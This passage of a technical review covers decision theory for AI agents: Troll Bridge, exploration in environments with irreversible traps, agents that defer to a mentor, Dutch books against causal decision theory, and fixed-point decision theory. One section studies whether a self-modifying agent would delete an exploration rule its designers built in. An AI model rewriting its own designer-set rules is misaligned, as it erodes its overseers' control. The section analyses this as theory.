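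The same reader also defended the idea that an action can affect the consistency of PA, arguing that if someone who reasons in PA saw a ball both stop and keep rolling, PA would be inconsistent. In that sense, the ball and the agent both determine whether PA is consistent. Demski answered that this confuses the theory with the world. PA proves that nothing can both happen and not happen, so an agent that uses PA is certain that the ball won't do both, but it can't be certain that PA has no proof of a contradiction.

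Demski described a chess player who avoids a winning queen move because only a bad player would make it. He meant to show that an agent shouldn't choose an action based on what an onlooker would infer from it. When a reader asked for a real game with this structure, he suggested making the troll the opponent. The troll can read the player's program, and it lets a certain strategy succeed only if the player chose it for a good reason.

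Demski had conceded that the proof-based agent may have a separate reason to think crossing foolish, but the agent that weighs risks has no such reason. It could treat crossing as a gamble with good odds, and only the Löbian argument counts against it. Demski therefore considers the agent's reasoning entirely circular. This seems the better view of the probabilistic version, since the inference about the agent's code is correct only because the agent acts on it.

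Demski doesn't think real agents are likely to meet such trolls. He uses the example to test theories of what would happen if an agent acted differently, because those theories are hard to check in realistic situations. The result leaves him with a dilemma about the chicken rule, because without it an agent is open to spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls, but with it the agent refuses to cross a bridge that would have held. He leaves open whether to look for an entirely different defence against spurious proofs or accept that Troll Bridge is too hard.

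A comment on *Musings on Exploration* suggests a compromise in which the agent generally uses the chicken rule but can decide not to use it at the bridge. That decision would itself be a Newcomb-like problem, because what the agent would do if it saw a proof of its own action affects how well it can reason when it sees no such proof.

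## Exploration when a mistake cannot be undone (2018–2026)

In the repeated version of Troll Bridge, an agent that loses the bridge in one round gets a new one in the next, but many real mistakes cannot be undone. *Musings on Exploration* lists launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward when close to the ground, and overwriting one's own source code with random bits. Each leads into a trap, a state of loss that no later action can repair.

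Suppose one action is fatal and ε-exploration makes the agent take it with probability ε in every round. The agent then survives n rounds with probability (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.01, its chance of survival is 37 percent after 100 rounds, 0.7 percent after 500, and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000. Making ε ten times smaller lets the agent last only about ten times as long.

Exploring less and less often doesn't necessarily help. If the agent takes the fatal action with probability 1/t in round t, starting from round 2, its chance of surviving through round n is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … × (n − 1)/n = 1/n, which shrinks to zero. If the probability is 1/t² instead, the agent has a 50 percent chance of surviving forever, but, as with the slot machines, it may never try a good action. Any rate high enough to make it certain to try every action also makes it certain to die. An agent could leave out an action it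 knew was fatal, but forced exploration is meant for actions it doesn't yet understand.

### Trying everything in every possible world

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that no method of exploring can avoid this if it guarantees eventual success in every computable environment. They use AIXI's setting and define a policy's value as the discounted average of its future rewards. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the gap between its value and the best value achievable from its current situation shrinks to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of that gap over time shrinks to zero.

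This is a lenient standard. An agent in a trap where every action gives 0 forever has no gap, so it counts as optimal. Sublinear regret, the usual goal in bandit problems, is much stricter because it compares the agent with what was possible from the start.

The theorem assumes that the true environment has no "heaven", meaning that the agent's value never approaches the maximum of 1. An event counts as a danger, or is "accessible infinitely often", if the agent keeps returning to recognizable situations in which some fixed plan, carried out for a set number of steps, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. Cohen and colleagues proved that for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, with probability 1, every event either happens or stops being accessible.

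The idea of the proof is easiest to see with a one-step plan, such as pressing a red button that is repeatedly available.

1. Suppose the agent presses the button n times and never again.
2. Imagine an environment that matches the true one until the button has been pressed n + 1 times, and then gives the maximum reward forever. This environment is computable, so the agent has to succeed there too.
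3. The agent never makes the extra press, so it sees the same things in both environments and behaves the same way. In the imaginary one, it could reach a value of 1 whenever the button is available, but its actual value stays below 1. The gap doesn't shrink to zero, which contradicts the guarantee.
4. The agent therefore presses the button infinitely often. If each press destroys it with probability at least q, it survives m presses with probability at most (1 − q)^m, which shrinks to zero.

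The imaginary environment is the reverse of Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior because it rewards the agent forever, instead of punishing it, for leaving its policy.

If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or loses every recognizable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world could lose all such opportunities only by losing most of its other abilities too, and note that mental hospitals treat even pens as dangerous. The result for weakly optimal agents is slightly weaker, covering only opportunities that make up a lasting share of all rounds. These results apply to BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling, which researchers have proposed as fixes for AIXI's lock-in, even in environments that have a heaven.

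*Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a post announcing the result, drew the objection that the theorem concerns agents that must do well in every possible universe, including those where the laws of physics change tomorrow. Someone who knows the laws won't change can do well without trying everything. The post's author agreed that the true environment has a best policy, but replied that people are only "pretty sure" about the laws of physics, and that more ordinary uncertainty still forces a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

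The objection is right about the theorem's scope. Step 2 relies on an environment that few people would take seriously, and the proof does not apply to an agent that may ignore that environment. The theorem is therefore better read as an argument against demanding such a broad guarantee. One of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, accepting that he might be missing out forever.

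### Exploring only when the information is worth the risk

*Musings on Exploration* recommends that an agent explore only when it believes that an action isn't a trap and that what it learns will outweigh what it loses by exploring. AIXI already plans this way, and such an agent may stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of ½. The other has a 50 percent chance of never giving a reward. Otherwise, it gives 0 before some unknown round and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875 on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it in round 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward is only 1 in 103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent gives up, even if the rewards would have started in the next round. Given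 their theorem, Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable.

The agent's prior matters more when the environment contains traps. Even an agent that follows its beliefs perfectly may never try a safe action because it overestimates the danger, and so never correct the belief, like the learner who feared that one pull would stop all payments. It may also underestimate the danger of a fatal action, try it and die.

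*Musings on Exploration* predicts that most false fears will disappear as the agent learns about the world. Small nuclear tests in uninhabited areas show what a full arsenal would do, and a physicist who fears that a giant particle accelerator would destroy the universe may be able to test the relevant physics at lower energies. A fear survives only if the agent cannot tell the dangerous world from the safe one without taking the action. This argument is plausible for traps that obey general laws, but it does not guarantee that false fears will disappear under an arbitrary prior.

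A reader suggested that agents using logical inductors could let others take most of the risk. An agent with a very large brain could simulate a somewhat smaller agent facing the same choice and learn from what happens to it. The post's author replied that the usual exploration rule still makes each agent explore forever, so learning from others doesn't reduce its own risk.

### Delegating to someone who knows the dangers

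*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the dilemma to a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no evidence about which is which, so it can't safely try or ignore either one. It needs another source of information, such as an adviser who already knows.

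Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves a regret bound for a learner that can fall into traps and never gets a fresh start, but can occasionally let an adviser choose an action. The learner uses a form of Thompson sampling, plus a procedure for deciding when to delegate. The adviser must take only safe actions and must have some chance of taking the best one. The learner can then safely copy anything the adviser has done in the same situation, and the adviser will eventually take the best action. The learner can therefore outperform an adviser who rarely chooses well. The analysis covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, situations and actions, and the algorithm must be tuned in advance for a particular discount rate.

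In a comment on *Musings on Exploration*, Kosoy argues that, besides false fears, an agent faces danger from simple hypotheses that can predict everything correctly up to a critical moment and then switch to predictions that manipulate it. Nothing the agent has seen before that moment helps it decide whether to believe such a hypothesis, and its decision may be irreversible, but a delegating agent can hand that decision over.

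Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee for environments with no limit on the number of situations. Mentee defers to a mentor, letting the mentor act, more often when it expects to learn more from that. They report that Mentee's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the chance that it defers falls to zero. However, Mentee is an idealized Bayesian reasoner, and the mentor's true policy must be among the hypotheses it considers.

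A designer could instead have the human veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues prefer this when the human can recognize the danger, but they suspect that in complex environments people avoid some disastrous sequences of actions only because those sequences would never occur to them. Such people can safely demonstrate what to do but can't reliably spot the danger in a machine's proposals.

### How often the agent has to ask

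In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied how much help an agent needs over T rounds. In each round, the agent sees an input, such as a patient's test results, and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Its payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is its chance of getting through every round. Regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's. The agent never sees the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers.

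The agent can reuse the mentor's answers on similar inputs because of an assumption called local generalization. Under this assumption, reusing an answer on an input a distance d away changes the payoff by at most L × d, where L is a constant.

Even then, Plaut and colleagues proved that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks falls to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, so it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. For example, suppose the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 times in a million rounds. Their construction divides the range into 10,000 equal sections and chooses the right action in each one independently. The agent never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess in those and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess adds an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but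 about 450,000 of them reduce the agent's chance of survival to roughly 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to survive.

The agent fails here because an answer in one section reveals nothing about the others. Plaut and colleagues therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. (Formally, the class has finite Littlestone dimension, or it has finite VC dimension and the inputs aren't too concentrated. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary patterns of answers a class can fit.)

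Their algorithm gives every candidate policy a weight and updates the weights by asking the mentor at random times. It usually follows a policy drawn according to these weights, but it asks the mentor first if it has no record of the mentor choosing the proposed action for a similar input. The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and asking about unfamiliar inputs limits the harm from each mistake.

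With one-dimensional inputs, the agent makes about T^(1/3) mistakes over T rounds, and each adds a risk of about T^(−2/3), so the total added risk is about T^(−1/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent would make 100 mistakes in a million rounds, each adding a risk of 1 in 10,000, for a total of 1 percent. It would ask roughly 100,000 questions. Both the total risk and the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question fall towards zero as T grows.

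An agent that avoids catastrophe may still achieve very little. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues adds rewards and lets each action affect which situations come later, with no way to start over. A single wrong action can forfeit the reward from all remaining rounds. They prove that, over T rounds, the agent's total loss compared with the mentor is at most T + 1 times its total added risk in the catastrophe problem. Since that risk falls to zero, so does the average loss per round.

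The bounds on total loss and on the number of questions both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. For a million rounds, this is about 32,000 with one dimension but 530,000 with ten, more than half of all rounds. The agent also has to measure perfectly how far a new situation is from familiar ones, which Plaut and colleagues consider a major open problem. The bounds compare the agent only with its mentor, so they guarantee little if the mentor is reckless.

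An agent with nobody to ask may still be able to do nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) models an agent that either abstains, for a reward of 0, or follows an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy works well in one familiar situation, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from there. Over T rounds, the agent explores only within a distance of ln T. For a million rounds that distance is about 14, so the agent can lose at most roughly 14L in one round. It stops following the policy in any small region once the evidence shows that doing so causes harm there. If the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, its average loss per round falls to zero.

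This caution works only if some inputs are close to familiar ones. If every input is at distance T, acting even once could lose about L × T, while always abstaining could give up a total reward of T. Liaw and Plaut proved that no algorithm can avoid both risks. They also acknowledge that no mistake in their model is irreparable in every sense, because a long enough run makes up for any fixed loss. In a true trap, a longer run would not make up for the loss.

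### Traps depend on how one divides up uncertainty

Each of these guarantees covers every environment in some class, and Kosoy points out that whether a class contains traps depends partly on how one describes it. Suppose action A leads to heaven with probability 70 percent and to hell otherwise, and action B leads to either with equal probability. If one describes this as a single environment with real randomness, A is the better choice and there is nothing to learn. One could also describe it as several deterministic environments, each with its own probability. If the two actions' outcomes are independent, then with probability 15 percent the agent is in an environment where A leads to hell and B leads to heaven. A is a trap there, and the agent can't find out in time. A Bayesian agent chooses A under either description, because its choice depends only on the overall probabilities.

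The same could happen in physics. If a deeper theory could predict quantum events that now seem random, a strategy that is optimal according to quantum theory might look suicidal to someone who knew the deeper theory. Kosoy concludes that nobody can realistically design an agent that will almost certainly handle every trap, but that designing one that is optimal according to our present beliefs is a meaningful goal. On this view, methods such as Thompson sampling are useful mainly because the optimal plan is harder to compute. Aiming for optimality according to present beliefs removes the need to succeed in every possible environment, but the agent still depends on the quality of those beliefs.

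### Whether an agent would delete its exploration rule

An agent that judges everything by its own beliefs may regard forced exploration as a defect. *Musings on Exploration* notes that AIXI, by its own probabilities, expects more reward from its usual policy than from that policy with exploration added. The post therefore predicts that an agent able to rewrite itself would delete its exploration rule as it matured. Similarly, a commuter who was almost sure that the back road was slower would stop trying it, and if she were wrong, she would have no way to find out.

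A commenter replied that an agent would keep the rule if the rule was useful and the agent could recognize this. The case is strongest for the chicken rule, which a sound agent never carries out but needs in order to reason about alternatives. The commenter thinks the same reasoning applies to exploration.

The argument is weaker there, because real exploration loses something each time, and an agent will accept that loss only if it doubts its own estimates. An ideal Bayesian agent already accounts for all its doubts in its calculation, so it has no reason to keep a rule that overrides the result. A more limited agent might keep the rule because it knows that its estimates are unreliable for actions it rarely takes.

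In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues study which sets of properties "tile", meaning that an agent that has them isn't motivated to alter them over time. Their simplest theorem concerns a version of updateless decision theory (UDT) that chooses its whole policy at once. It assumes that payoffs depend only on the agent's outward behaviour. Any policy that includes rewriting oneself then has the same payoff as one that behaves identically without rewriting, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

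Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later decision. They also consider a version of UDT that chooses each action separately, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent gets $10 for pressing a green button on both of two occasions, $5 for pressing a red one both times, and nothing for pressing one of each, and that it forgets its first choice before making the second. It presses red if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that it presses red on the other occasion. Such an agent would have a reason to rewrite itself, so the theorems for this version assume that these failures don't occur. The most developed theorem also assumes that the agent knows its own decision procedure and can estimate how good its later choices will be without knowing what they are.

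These results support voluntary exploration. If an agent believes that trying an unfamiliar action is part of the best policy, it has no reason to remove that trial from its plans. The results don't show that the agent would keep a rule that makes it explore against its beliefs, because the theorems concern agents that always maximize expected payoff. The assumption about outward behaviour also excludes Troll Bridge, where the payoff depends on why the agent crosses. The most developed theorem allows each rewrite to change the agent's response to only one observation, whereas deleting an exploration rule could change its behaviour in every later round.

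Demski and colleagues expect future theorems could relax this last restriction, but not remove it entirely for agents that learn. A learning agent can't find out from experience how good a permanent change to itself is, because it never sees all the consequences. Permanently deleting the exploration rule would be such a change.

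## Separating what an action would cause from what it is evidence for (2018–2025)

Exploration and the chicken rule both let an agent put a value on actions it would otherwise never take, and both give the troll in Troll Bridge something to punish. Eisenstat instead thought the agent failed because it valued crossing by what it would infer on learning that it had crossed, and he presented the problem as an argument for CDT.

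He and Demski use "CDT" for any theory that evaluates actions by counterfactual expectations, whatever those expectations are based on. Philosophers usually use the name for a theory about physical causes. In Demski's account, an expectation is counterfactual if it is still well defined for an action the agent knows it won't take.

### Expectations that need not follow proofs

The Löbian argument needs a step from "PA proves that crossing gives −10" to "the agent doesn't choose to cross". An EDT agent takes this step automatically, because it evaluates crossing by adding "I cross" to everything else it knows. If it also knows "if I cross, I get −10", it expects −10. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski calls this way of evaluating actions the inferential theory, and he expects almost any version of it to fail at the bridge.

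A counterfactual expectation doesn't have to match a conditional the agent has proved. The sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10" may be true only because the agent doesn't cross, so an agent could accept a proof of it and still expect +10 from crossing. The proof would then not stop the agent from crossing, and the argument from Löb's theorem would fail.

Demski resisted this answer for a long time because it seemed to require an account of logical causation, which nobody had. He gradually realized that Eisenstat wasn't relying on one. The laws of probability require the chances of rain and of no rain to add up to 1, but they don't determine how likely rain is. Eisenstat wanted to treat counterfactuals the same way, so that people could hold almost any counterfactual beliefs that satisfy a few consistency rules.

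### A theory with one firm rule

Demski calls the most liberal version of this idea permissive CDT. Its one firm rule is that counterfactual beliefs about an action must agree with what happens when the agent takes it. If the commuter believes the back road would take 40 minutes but drives it in 20, she has to give up the belief. While she stays on the main road, she can believe what she likes about the back road. The theory may have other rules, as long as they still allow a rational agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's Problem.

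Permissive CDT has no chicken rule, because the agent can evaluate an action even if it gives that action zero probability. It also has no forced exploration, because exploring could lead the agent into a trap. The agent experiments only when it thinks the information is worth what it might lose.

Demski wanted to know when such an agent would learn. He expected a guarantee to require that the environment contain no traps, that the agent get enough feedback about its payoffs, and probably that those payoffs not depend on predictions of its action. He hoped for a stronger result, that only the fear of traps stops a patient agent from exploring enough. He listed these as problems for others to work on, but he thought the theory was wrong and described it carefully mainly to show why.

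### A sure loss

Demski's main objection is a Dutch book, a series of bets that an agent accepts one at a time even though together they guarantee a loss. He sketched it in 2019 in *Dutch-Booking CDT* and later made it more rigorous. It applies to an agent whose counterfactual and conditional expectations differ for some action.

In a small version of Newcomb's Problem, a transparent box holds $1, and an opaque box holds $10 if a perfect predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box. A traditional CDT agent treats the contents of the opaque box as already settled. If it thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it will take only the opaque box, it also thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the box is full. Its counterfactual expectations are then $1 for taking one box and $2 for taking both, while its conditional expectations are $10 for one box and $1 for both.

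1. Before the agent chooses, a bookmaker offers it a contract for 50 cents. If the agent takes one box, the contract pays its winnings minus $1, so the agent would owe $1 if the box were empty. If it takes both boxes, the contract pays nothing.
2. The agent isn't choosing between boxes yet, so it values the contract by its ordinary probabilities. There is a 10 percent chance that it takes one box, and in that case it expects to win $10 and collect $9. The contract is worth 90 cents to it, and it buys.
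3. While the agent is choosing, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for 25 cents. The agent now uses counterfactual expectations. If it took both boxes, the contract would pay nothing. If it took one, it would expect to win $1, and the contract would pay $1 − $1 = 0. Selling looks better in both cases.
4. The agent sells. It has paid 50 cents and got 25 back, so it has lost 25 cents whichever boxes it takes.

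The same method works for any difference between the two expectations, as long as the action has some chance of happening. Demski concludes only that agents' counterfactual expectations should equal their conditional ones, not that agents should use EDT. Eisenstat, who had favored something like the permissive theory, eventually accepted the argument.

Academic philosophers have found similar cases. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a single choice in which following CDT loses money on average, and extends it to a Dutch book that takes place over time. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a case from the philosopher Arif Ahmed in which no bookmaker buys anything back. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take one box, and taking the second box adds nothing.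 After choosing, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was accurate. A bet that it was accurate wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was inaccurate wins $75 or loses $25.

The agent trusts the predictor, so it bets that the prediction was accurate whichever boxes it took. If it took one box, it gets $125 or −$75, depending on the prediction. Taking both boxes and betting against accuracy would have given $175 or −$25, which is $50 more in each case. If it took both boxes, it gets $25, but taking one box and betting against accuracy would have given $75. CDT therefore appears to lead the agent, one step at a time, to a combination that CDT would reject if the agent chose both steps together.

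### Objections to the Dutch book

Demski argues that considering a particular action gives the agent no new knowledge that would justify changing its mind about the contract. He says that nothing happens between the two offers, and that considering an action isn't the same as learning that one will take it. Even if the agent did learn something, it would sell the contract no matter what it learned, so it should never have bought it. The bookmaker has no inside information and needs only the agent's two expectations and the probability the agent gives to the action.

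Another objection is that owning the contract might change the choice, because an agent that could collect $9 for taking one box has a new reason to do so. Demski proposes making the bets too small to outweigh anything else. He admits this isn't completely convincing, since different laws of probability might apply to events the agent itself controls.

The requirement that the action have some chance of happening is a bigger limitation. If the agent is certain that it will take both boxes, it is also certain that the opaque box is empty, so it expects $1 from taking both boxes under either theory. The two theories may still give different expectations for taking one box, but the agent would pay nothing for a contract that depends on an action it is sure it won't take. If it thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that it will take one box, the contract is worth only about a thousandth of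 a cent. Forced exploration would keep the probability higher, but the permissive theory doesn't require it.

Demski replies that real agents are rarely certain of what they will do. A logical inductor, for example, usually can't predict exactly which action its own prices will favor. He also conjectures that a patient agent that doesn't fear traps would keep trying the action, because a large gap between the two expectations is a reason to find out which is right.

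Forced exploration causes a different problem for the argument. A reader pointed out that if the agent takes one box only when it explores, the bookmaker has no sure profit. In the example, the agent has paid 50 cents for the contract and plans to take both boxes and sell the contract for 25 cents. It carries out this plan 90 percent of the time. In the other 10 percent, exploration overrides the whole plan, including the sale, and the contract pays $9. The agent therefore gains 62.5 cents on average.

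Demski accepts that this agent isn't Dutch-booked, but argues that CDT still advises it to make the losing trade, and that a decision theory should give good advice to agents that explore. This is a weaker claim than the original, because the agent no longer loses money. In *When is CDT Dutch-Bookable?*, he asked readers to help find the assumptions a general theorem would need and the cases where the argument fails. He was also unsure how much weight Dutch books deserve. EDT agents can also want to bind their later selves, although nobody can exploit them in this way.

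### Why trying the other option may teach nothing

Demski's conjecture assumes that trying an action can close the gap between the two expectations, but under the permissive theory it may not. Suppose an agent faces the $1 and $10 boxes every day, and a logical inductor sets its counterfactual expectations. Some traders take the physical view, that the agent's choice doesn't affect what is in the opaque box. If p is the probability that the agent takes one box, these traders expect taking one box to pay 10p dollars and taking both to pay 10p + 1. Other traders take the logical view, that the prediction always matches the choice, and expect $10 from taking one box and $1 from taking both.

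As long as the physical view dominates the market, the agent prefers to take both boxes. When it is almost certain to take both, p is near zero and both groups expect it to get about $1. They disagree only about the option it rejects, so the agent can't learn from the result which group is right.

When the agent seems equally likely to choose either option, physical traders value one box at $5 and both boxes at $6. The agent will receive either $10 or $1, as logical traders predict, so the physical traders ought to lose money. A logical trader could buy one share in the payoff of one box for $5 and sell one share in the payoff of both boxes for $6.

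If the agent takes one box and gets $10, the first share rises to $10. But under the permissive theory, traders can still price what taking both boxes would have paid. The physical traders now know that the opaque box was full, so they price it at $11, and no later event can prove them wrong. If the agent instead takes both boxes and gets $1, they price what taking one box would have paid at $0.

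| What the agent takes | Profit on the one-box share | Profit on the two-box share | Total | Total with refunds for the option not taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $10 − $5 = $5 | $6 − $11 = −$5 | $0 | $5 |
| Both boxes | $0 − $5 = −$5 | $6 − $1 = $5 | $0 | $5 |

Demski left open whether logical traders would lose money or break even. With this strategy they break even, so they never gain enough influence to correct the market. The agent keeps believing that taking both boxes pays $1 more than taking one, and earns $1 a day instead of $10.

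If the market refunded bets on the option not taken, the logical trader would gain $5 whatever the agent did, and the physical traders would eventually run out of money. In Garrabrant's 5-and-10 example, refunds kept the rich trader from losing money on its error, but here they would keep the physical traders from profiting from a claim that nobody can check.

Eisenstat once defended the permissive agent's stubbornness. The agent might think that the predictor rewards it with $10 for taking one box as an experiment, but would leave the box empty if it took one box for the money. Since the agent takes one box only to experiment, everything it sees fits that belief. Demski agrees that an agent in such a world couldn't learn better. But he doesn't think this justifies a learning method that lets the physical view dominate forever in the ordinary problem, where simple experiments ought to correct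 it.

### Expectations that differ only inside a hypothesis

The Dutch book argument supports keeping counterfactual and conditional expectations equal, while Troll Bridge is an argument against calculating one from the other. Demski accepts both arguments and proposes that the two expectations should agree in situations the agent actually faces but may differ inside a hypothesis, such as the assumption that PA proves that crossing is disastrous.

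To show this is possible, he describes an agent that expects +10 from crossing and 0 from the stream on both kinds of expectation. Because the two kinds agree, a bookmaker has no difference to exploit. The Löbian argument now goes as follows.

1. Suppose PA proves that crossing gives −10. The agent's conditional expectation for crossing would then be −10.
2. Its counterfactual expectation doesn't have to follow the proof, so it can stay at +10.
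3. The agent chooses by its counterfactual expectation, so it crosses because crossing looks better.
4. That isn't one of the reasons the troll punishes, so the bridge holds and the agent gets +10.

The assumed proof no longer makes its own conclusion true, so Löb's theorem doesn't give a proof that crossing is bad. Without that proof, the conditional expectation can also stay at +10. The two expectations would have differed only if the proof had existed.

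Demski considers a troll that blows up the bridge whenever the agent's conditional and counterfactual expectations differ. The assumed proof of disaster would lower the conditional expectation but not the counterfactual one, so the troll would blow up the bridge. The proof would again make its own conclusion true, so by Löb's theorem it would exist. An agent whose counterfactual expectation stayed at +10 would cross and be blown up.

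In Demski's view, this troll punishes everyone who decides differently from EDT, and since EDT doesn't cross, nobody should. Unlike the original puzzle, this one leaves the agent no safe way to cross. Demski's answer seems fair, though it means that the middle course beats EDT only against trolls that punish something else. In a repeated version, one explosion would correct the agent, because its counterfactual expectation for an action must match the result when it takes that action.

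### What nobody has built

Demski stipulates that the two expectations agree in the example, but a full theory would have to explain why. He calls the theory he wants restrictive CDT. Its rules would bring counterfactual expectations steadily closer to conditional ones as the agent gets good feedback, without letting a proof change a counterfactual expectation directly. In 2021 he wrote that he had "not yet concretely constructed any way out".

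He suggested two ways to build one. The first is to add rules to the permissive theory until it learns the logical view in the $1 and $10 problem without failing at the bridge. He didn't say which rules would do this.

The second is to use refunded bets. The conditional bets in a logical inductor are combinations of ordinary shares, so proofs affect their prices. If the market accepts a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, a share in "the agent crosses safely" becomes worthless, and the conditional expectation for crossing falls with it. Demski wanted a contract that pays according to the result if the agent crosses, returns the money if it doesn't, and has a price unaffected by proofs about what crossing would lead to. He thought someone had once worked out something similar for logical inductors, but he, Garrabrant and Eisenstat couldn't quickly reconstruct it, and he suspected that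 proofs had affected its prices too.

Such a contract would also conflict with the usual formula for conditional probability. Some philosophers reject the formula as a definition because it doesn't cover actions of probability zero, but they still accept it for every other action. Demski's contracts could conflict with it even when the action has a nonzero probability.

Using refunded bets would probably also mean restoring the chicken rule, since the bets provide no information about an action that the agent never takes. Demski doesn't think this would make the Löbian argument work again. An agent that asked why it might have crossed would find two possible explanations, the chicken rule and a high price for the contract on crossing. The high price would be a good reason to cross, so the agent couldn't conclude that the bridge would explode.

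Readers later asked whether anyone had seriously attempted the mathematics. One offered a theory that crosses the bridge and keeps counterfactual and conditional expectations consistent, but it had no account of learning, and whether it took one box in Newcomb's Problem depended on the problem's setup. The wider family of logical decision theories has the same difficulty with definitions. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* concedes that functional decision theory, one of these theories, may be underdefined, and sketches a variant meant to avoid objections from Schwarz and the philosopher Will MacAskill.

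### Choosing what to believe

In 2023, Demski described a more radical idea, *FixDT* (short for fixed-point decision theory), which he credits mainly to Garrabrant and Eisenstat. It starts from cases in which believing something helps to make it true. Suppose a jumper will clear a ditch if she is certain she will, and fail if she is certain she won't. Either belief would be accurate once she held it, so she can't choose between them on accuracy alone.

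A FixDT agent represents its view of the world as a function f, where f(x) is the probability an event would have if the agent assigned it probability x. The agent may settle only on a fixed point, where f(x) = x, because holding any other belief would make that belief wrong. At least one fixed point exists if f is continuous. If there are several, the agent picks the one with the best expected results. The jumper has fixed points at 0 and 1, and she should choose 1.

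Demski hoped that choosing beliefs could replace ordinary decisions. If a robot's motor starts when the robot is confident enough that it will, then the robot can start the motor by choosing to believe that it will start, and doesn't need a separate list of possible actions. But the robot would have to learn which parts of the world respond to its beliefs, and Demski doubts that it can do this in general.

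Suppose the jumper gives some weight to a false hypothesis that her chance of success is always half of whatever she believes it to be. Certainty of success is then no longer a fixed point, because even if she were certain, the mixture of the two hypotheses would give success a probability below 1. Certainty of failure is still a fixed point, so she settles on it and fails every time. Both hypotheses predict those failures, so the false one never loses credibility.

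This is lock-in again, but exploration doesn't fit the theory, because to test whether confidence works, the jumper would have to be confident while her own view of the world implied that she shouldn't be. Demski acknowledged in reply to a reader that an agent can't use exploration to confirm a fixed point it didn't already believe in, unless it breaks the rule against self-refuting beliefs.

He thinks an agent can learn the fixed points that attract nearby beliefs. Suppose the robot's motor starts 65 percent of the time when the robot gives it a 60 percent chance. Observations then favor hypotheses that raise the estimate towards 100 percent. Below 50 percent, they favor hypotheses that lower it towards zero. The robot can learn to turn the motor fully on or off, but not to start it exactly 50 percent of the time, because any small error in the estimate grows.

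Demski worries that the attractive fixed points can be terrible while the others are wonderful, although one reader saw nothing wrong with settling for the attractive ones. In one of Demski's examples, a news network honestly forecasts bank runs, and slightly more runs happen than it forecasts. It keeps raising its forecasts to match, which causes more runs. If it reported lower numbers, they would no longer be accurate enough to count as probabilities, and viewers could learn to adjust them back up.

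Demski presents these as reasons for pessimism, not as proof that FixDT can't work. He compares the false hypothesis to a rich trader that rules out an option without ever having to pay. The best remedy he knows for that problem is Caspar Oesterheld's form of decision market, but he has no specific proposal for combining it with FixDT.

### Loosening the hold of logic

An agent could also cross the bridge if it never fully trusted proofs. Demski finds this unprincipled, but in a discussion of infra-Bayesian learners, which plan for the worst case among several hypotheses, he said he couldn't name a decision problem that an agent would fail just because it didn't give every provable sentence probability 1. Infra-Bayesian learners may cross the bridge by discarding any hypothesis that keeps them off it. That would solve the practical problem, but it wouldn't explain how an agent that reasons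 logically should think about crossing.

Another reader suggested that looseness needs no special justification, because even an agent designed to follow logic exactly can't be sure that it won't malfunction. This is true of any physical machine. But such doubts can also make a good action look worse, as in Soares and Fallenstein's cosmic-ray example.

A more systematic approach is to change the logic. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, studies formal logics of knowledge and belief for agents that can reason about self-referential sentences. Löb's theorem applies to an agent's beliefs, as well as to proofs in PA, if four conditions hold.

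- The agent can form a sentence B equivalent to "if I believe B, then S".
- If it believes A and "if A, then C", it believes C.
- If it believes A, it believes that it believes A.
- It believes every theorem of its logic.

Ahrenbach shows that the most common logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent under these conditions. The standard logic of belief, for example, includes the rule that the agent never believes a contradiction.

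1. Since that rule is a theorem, "if I believe a contradiction, then the contradiction is true" is also a theorem, because its first part is always false.
2. The agent believes every theorem, so it believes this one.
3. By Löb's theorem, it therefore believes the contradiction, which the rule forbids.

The usual logics of knowledge do no better, because they include the rule that whatever an agent knows is true. Combined with Löb's theorem, this rule implies that the agent knows everything.

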